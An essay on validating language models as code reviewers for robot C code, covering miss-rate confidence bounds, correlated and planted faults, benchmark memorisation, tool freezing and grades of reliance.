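The developer also has to define "finds". In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to review modules in Verilog, a chip-design language, and checked their explanations. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74 per cent of the faulty modules but identified the real defect in only 41 per cent. Its miss rate was therefore 26 per cent if flagging the module is enough, and 59 per cent if the model must identify the defect. For the example claim, the model should have to name the write and explain how it can go out of bounds.

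The test modules should have the same mix of lengths as the modules in the robot's code. In the test on embedded C with interrupts, a model working alone found most faults in programs of about 57 lines and few in programs ten times as long. Results on 60-line modules would therefore give little evidence of how well a model reviews a 450-line module.

Finally, the claim needs a limit on false alarms, because a reviewer that rejects everything never misses a fault. Mahmud paired every faulty module with a correct one for the same specification. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of the 114 faulty modules but rejected 13.2 per cent of the correct ones.

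### How many faults without a miss

If a model misses a share *m* of all faults, it finds any one fault with probability 1 − *m*, and all of *n* independent faults with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 40 faults the bound is 7.2 per cent. A perfect score on 40 faults, such as EVIDENT's, therefore can't rule out a tool that misses one fault in 14. Gemini's 114 faults give a bound of 2.6 per cent. Misses make the requirement steeper:

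| Upper bound on the miss rate | Faults needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The developer must decide how many faults to use before the test begins. Suppose the model misses one of 299, which puts the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its miss rate at about 1.6 per cent. If the developer then revises the prompt, the retest needs 299 new faults. The revised prompt is tailored to the fault the model missed, so a perfect score on the original faults would prove very little.

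A model can have a good overall figure and still miss many faults of one kind. If only 20 of the 299 faults are writes through a pointer supplied by another module, the bound for that kind of fault is 13.9 per cent. A team whose code contains many such writes should use that bound.

### Repeated runs and related faults

A developer with a set of 40 faults could have the model review each one 75 times and collect 3,000 verdicts. It would be wrong to put 3,000 into the formula, which would give a bound of 0.1 per cent. Suppose the model always misses one kind of fault, which makes up 5 per cent of real faults, and catches all others. There is a 13 per cent chance that a random sample of 40 contains none of that kind. All 3,000 verdicts would then be correct, although the model misses one real fault in 20.

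When Mahmud asked each of three models to review every module five times, 93 to 94 per cent of the modules got the same verdict all five times. Repeated runs are still worth doing because they show which verdicts are unstable, but they don't increase the sample size.

The scoring should also match how the team will use the model. Li and colleagues ran each method three times per warning and reported the majority outcome, so a team that runs the tool once might get worse results.

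Testing a model on separate faults can provide little more evidence than repeated runs on the same fault. If an engineer made the same off-by-one mistake in ten copying loops, a model that recognises it in one loop will probably recognise it in the others. Nearly all of EVIDENT's 40 faults came from two groups of drivers, so the true bound is probably looser than 7.2 per cent.

Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of faults by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the size of each group of related faults and *r* is the correlation within a group. With 300 faults in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the sample is equivalent to about 107 independent faults, and the bound rises from 1 to 2.8 per cent. A test with no misses gives no information about *r*, so the developer has to assume a value and justify it. Taking only one fault from each module is simpler, much as Mahmud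 kept one pair per design.

Correcting for related tasks can widen a confidence interval considerably. In Dan's robot repair benchmark, Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded on 69 of the 94 tasks in the main analysis, or 73 per cent. Dan allowed for tasks built from the same faults and obtained a 95 per cent interval of 54 to 90 per cent. Treating the tasks as independent would have given roughly 64 to 82 per cent. About two dozen independent tasks would give an interval as wide as Dan's.

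### Test faults from past defects

A team's own bug records are a natural starting point because they contain real faults from the right kind of code, but they include only the faults that somebody found. Human reviewers had caught half of the public bugs that Yang and colleagues used, and had missed the other half, which were found later. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2 per cent of those they had missed. A team that takes its test faults from old review comments will therefore probably overestimate how well the model finds faults that people overlook.

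Records can also be wrong. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly faulty modules were correct and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the misses. For out-of-bounds writes, AddressSanitizer can settle most doubts, since at least one input should trigger a report in the faulty version but not in the repaired one. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a similar rule, which requires each label to be confirmed by mechanical checks, such as replaying the fault on several versions of the code, or by human judgment. The developer should check the labels before seeing any verdicts. Otherwise it will be tempted to examine only the misses and explain them away.

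Another problem with public defects is that a model may remember them from training. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that models have probably trained on Juliet, a public collection of small faulty programs, so a high score there may reflect recall. *BenchChecker* (2026) points out that makers of closed models don't disclose their training data. A fix published before a model's training cutoff is probably in that data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites an experiment in which models had to name the faulty file from a bug report alone. They were right up to 76 per cent of the time on a well-known benchmark, but at most 53 per cent on other projects.

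A robot maker's private code largely avoids this problem, but it may be harder to review. Detection fell by up to 25.5 per cent on the private code that Yang and colleagues tested. Only 22.8 per cent of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 per cent of the public ones. Published miss rates may therefore understate how many bugs a model would miss in a robot maker's code, even if the model has memorised none of the public bugs.

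### Recent faults and planted ones

A developer can rule out memory by testing the model on faults that engineers fixed after its training data ends. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) did this with five C and C++ projects, using fixes 10 to 12 months newer than the training data. The agent still sorted an analyser's warnings with an F1 score of 95.5 per cent, which is good evidence that its skill at triage, at least, didn't depend on memory.

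Few known faults were fixed too recently to appear in current models' training data. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the training data of Anthropic's current models runs to June 2026, and several Chinese developers state no date in the sources it examined. Six months of fixes are unlikely to contain 299 out-of-bounds writes in small C modules like the robot's. Recently fixed faults may also be too easy for a model to find, because engineers now find many faults with the help of models.

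Planting faults in correct code can supply enough of them for a large test. A program can make a small change, such as replacing `i < n` with `i <= n`, in a thousand places. Testers call the altered versions mutants and use them to judge how thorough a set of tests is. Research on how well mutants stand in for real faults is divided. In 2005, Andrews concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, 2014) reports that, in experiments with 357 real faults from five open-source programs, tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults. This helps a team choose the better of two sets of tests, but it doesn't mean that a set that misses 1 per cent of mutants will miss 1 per cent of real faults.

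Other results are less encouraging. Natella and Cotroneo (2013), in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, found that up to 72 per cent of planted faults were unlike those left in finished software, because ordinary regression tests consistently caught them. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on C programs for more than 80 processor-years. In the 16 programs taken from a bug-finding contest, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs but none of the 50 known real ones. The planted bugs tended to lie on or near the path the program takes with ordinary inputs.

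Mahmud's comparison is the most relevant because it tested language models as reviewers. Twelve models each reviewed the same 42 designs for 42 real faults and 42 planted ones. Together they missed the real faults in 28 of 504 attempts (5.6 per cent) and the planted faults in 9 of 504 (1.8 per cent), so a developer who relied on the planted faults would have underestimated the miss rate for real ones. These rates are less certain than 504 attempts would suggest because there were only 42 faults of each kind. The real faults also came mainly from code that other models had written.

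Mahmud suggests that a planted fault changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that looks right. This may be why planted faults, or mutants, are better for judging tests than for judging reviewers. A reviewer may notice that the code looks odd, which makes no difference to a test. The planted bugs that Kumar and colleagues used covered a median of five lines and followed familiar patterns.

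Teams can make planted faults more realistic by discarding any that the compiler or the project's usual tests catch. If this removes 72 per cent of the faults, keeping 299 requires planting 1,068. A model can also write the faults. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports that such faults resemble real ones more closely, although more of them are duplicates or fail to compile. Using the same model to write the faults and review the code would be unwise, because it might plant only the kinds of fault it can recognise. `store` is a good pattern for planted faults because its guard looks sufficient but a type makes it fail.

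The developer should report results from each source separately. If the model misses none of 40 past defects and none of 299 planted faults, the upper bounds on its miss rate are 7.2 per cent for past defects and 1 per cent for planted faults. Pooling them gives 0.9 per cent, which mostly reflects the planted faults. If real faults were three times as likely to be missed, as in Mahmud's comparison, a 1 per cent bound on planted faults would suggest about 3 per cent for real ones.

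### Keeping the tool that passed the test

All this evidence applies to one tool, which includes the prompt and settings as well as the model. Mahmud's models gave a verdict and then a reason. Asking for the reason first, with no other change, raised the accuracy of three of the models by an average of eight percentage points. More reasoning effort raised detection from 36 to 57 per cent for one model that Yang and colleagues tested. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) found consistently poorer results when models received no description of what the code was for.

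Freezing the tool therefore means not changing the model version, prompt, output format, effort and sampling settings, or the software that selects the context. Li and colleagues make a good start by giving the dated version of GPT-5.5 and the exact release of Frama-C they used. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that ISO 26262 already covers change and configuration management, so the idea should be familiar to assessors.

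For each review, the team should log a hash of the source code, everything it sent to the model, the complete reply, and the model version. It should also log failed requests and shortened inputs. If the software cut off the last 80 lines of a module to save space, the model has not reviewed those lines, and a clean report on the module provides no evidence about them.

Any change to the frozen parts calls for revalidation. In the comparisons by Yang and colleagues, some upgrades improved results overall but had a regression rate of 8.9 per cent, counting bugs that only the older model had found. For upgrades to Claude Opus 5, the rate was at most 1.2 per cent. Some of these regressions may be ordinary variation between runs. But if a new version missed four of the 299 faults, the upper bound on its miss rate would rise from 1 to about 3 per cent.

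Running the test again is fairly cheap. A review with Claude Opus 5 cost Yang and colleagues an average of $2.97, so reviewing 299 faulty modules would cost about $890, and reviewing their correct versions would cost about the same. Collecting the faults costs more. Once the team has used the results from one set of faults to choose between prompts or models, it needs new faults for the final test.

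With a hosted model, the provider may withdraw the tested version or change the software that runs it. The team also has to send its test faults to the provider, and should make sure they can't end up in training data. An open-weight model avoids both problems. The team can keep the weights for as long as the robot is in service and verify their checksum. It still has to freeze the software that runs the model, and preferably the hardware, because small differences in rounding can change an answer.

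Open-weight models do not necessarily miss more faults than hosted ones. In Mahmud's test, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b missed two of the 114 faulty modules and the hosted Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four, a difference too small to matter. Llama 3.3 70B, also open-weight, missed 30. However, gpt-oss-120b rejected 14.9 per cent of the correct modules, compared with 1.8 per cent for Haiku. A claim that has to hold for ten years is much easier to defend with a local model that misses few faults, even if engineers spend more time on false alarms.

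If the model is hosted, the team should also run a small set of known faults through it every week to detect unannounced changes. If the miss rate had risen to 10 per cent, a set of 30 faults would reveal at least one miss 96 per cent of the time. If it had risen to only 3 per cent, the chance would be 60 per cent, so the weekly check can't replace the full test.

### Does the figure carry over to new code?

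An assessor may object that a miss rate measured on last year's faults is weak evidence about next year's code. The formula assumes that the test faults are a random sample of the faults the model will meet, and nobody can sample code that doesn't exist yet. The robot may get a new scanner, or a coding agent may start writing the modules and make different mistakes. The differences in miss rate between public and private code, and between planted and real faults, show how far a rate can shift.

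Supporters of the model can reply that assessors accept human reviewers without such a figure. No standard requires an engineer to find 299 faults in a row. Measured detection rates for people are also low. *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) reports that inspections detected 34 per cent of defects on average, with a median of 30 per cent and a range from 8.5 to 92.7 per cent. In one surveyed study, inspectors missed 35 per cent of initialisation faults and 79 per cent of data faults.

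Human reviewers' results also depend on the circumstances of the review. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which developers often missed a common, easy-to-spot vulnerability, though many others found it after being told one was there. In *First Come First Served* (2022), reviewers tended to find whichever of two planted defects came first in the change.

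These figures don't give a miss rate for a robotics engineer. Wagner's studies are old, cover documents as well as code, and are weighted equally regardless of size. An engineer looking only for out-of-bounds writes in a short module may do far better. Yang and colleagues report that humans detected 50 per cent of bugs, but only because half the bugs they chose were ones that reviewers had caught.

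Still, the reply is right that a comparison with people needs relatively little evidence. Suppose a team's engineers miss 30 per cent of out-of-bounds writes, which would be much better than Wagner's average. Finding nine independent, representative faults of this kind in a row is enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model misses a smaller share than the engineers do. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence takes 299 in a row.

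But the comparison only justifies replacing a human review with a model's for that kind of fault. Neither review proves that the code is safe. Safety standards require tests and analysis as well as reviews, so an engineer's clean report is never the only evidence. Different engineers also miss different faults, while a single model can repeat the same mistake in every module it reviews.

The team can reduce doubt about new code by continuing to measure how well the model reviews it. People can recheck a random sample of modules that the model passed, without knowing its verdict. If they find no out-of-bounds write in 299 modules, the team can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of passed modules contain one that these people would have noticed. If people notice only a third of such faults, the true figure could be up to 3 per cent. The team can also plant a few faults in current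 changes to see whether the model catches them, then remove them before merging.

### Four grades of credit

How much of this evidence a developer needs depends on what the team will stop doing because of the model's report.

| Grade of credit | What the team may stop doing | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing, and the report isn't part of the safety records | none |
| Extra reader | nothing, and a clean report counts for nothing | share of reports that are right on the team's own code; signs that people still read as carefully |
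| Reduced human review | one of two human reviews, or the human search for one kind of fault | model and engineers tested on the same faults, with dozens of real ones of each kind; a frozen tool; random rechecks |
| Sole reviewer | every other search for that kind of fault | at least 299 real, independent faults without a miss, or 2,995 for a bound of 0.1 per cent; a new test after every change; reasons to expect similar faults in future code |

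A team can give a model the second grade today. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* proposes a process that belongs in the third grade. The programmer and the model revise a change until the model has no more suggestions, and a named person then decides whether someone else must review the change, based on how critical or complex it is. For robotics code, that person should follow a written rule, such as requiring human review of any module that can affect motion.

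The highest acceptable miss rate for a sole reviewer depends on how many faults reach it. If a team's programmers introduce 20 out-of-bounds writes a year, a miss rate of 7.2 per cent lets through one or two a year on average. A rate of 1 per cent lets through one every five years, and 0.1 per cent one every 50. Whether one every five years is tolerable depends on what other safeguards would stop the arm.

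The fourth grade is hardly worth the effort for out-of-bounds writes, though, because a sound analyser can rule them out in many small C modules without any sample of faults. A model would be more useful for finding wrong units and missing checks, which general-purpose analysers can't rule out, but few robot makers could collect even 40 real, independent examples of those faults.
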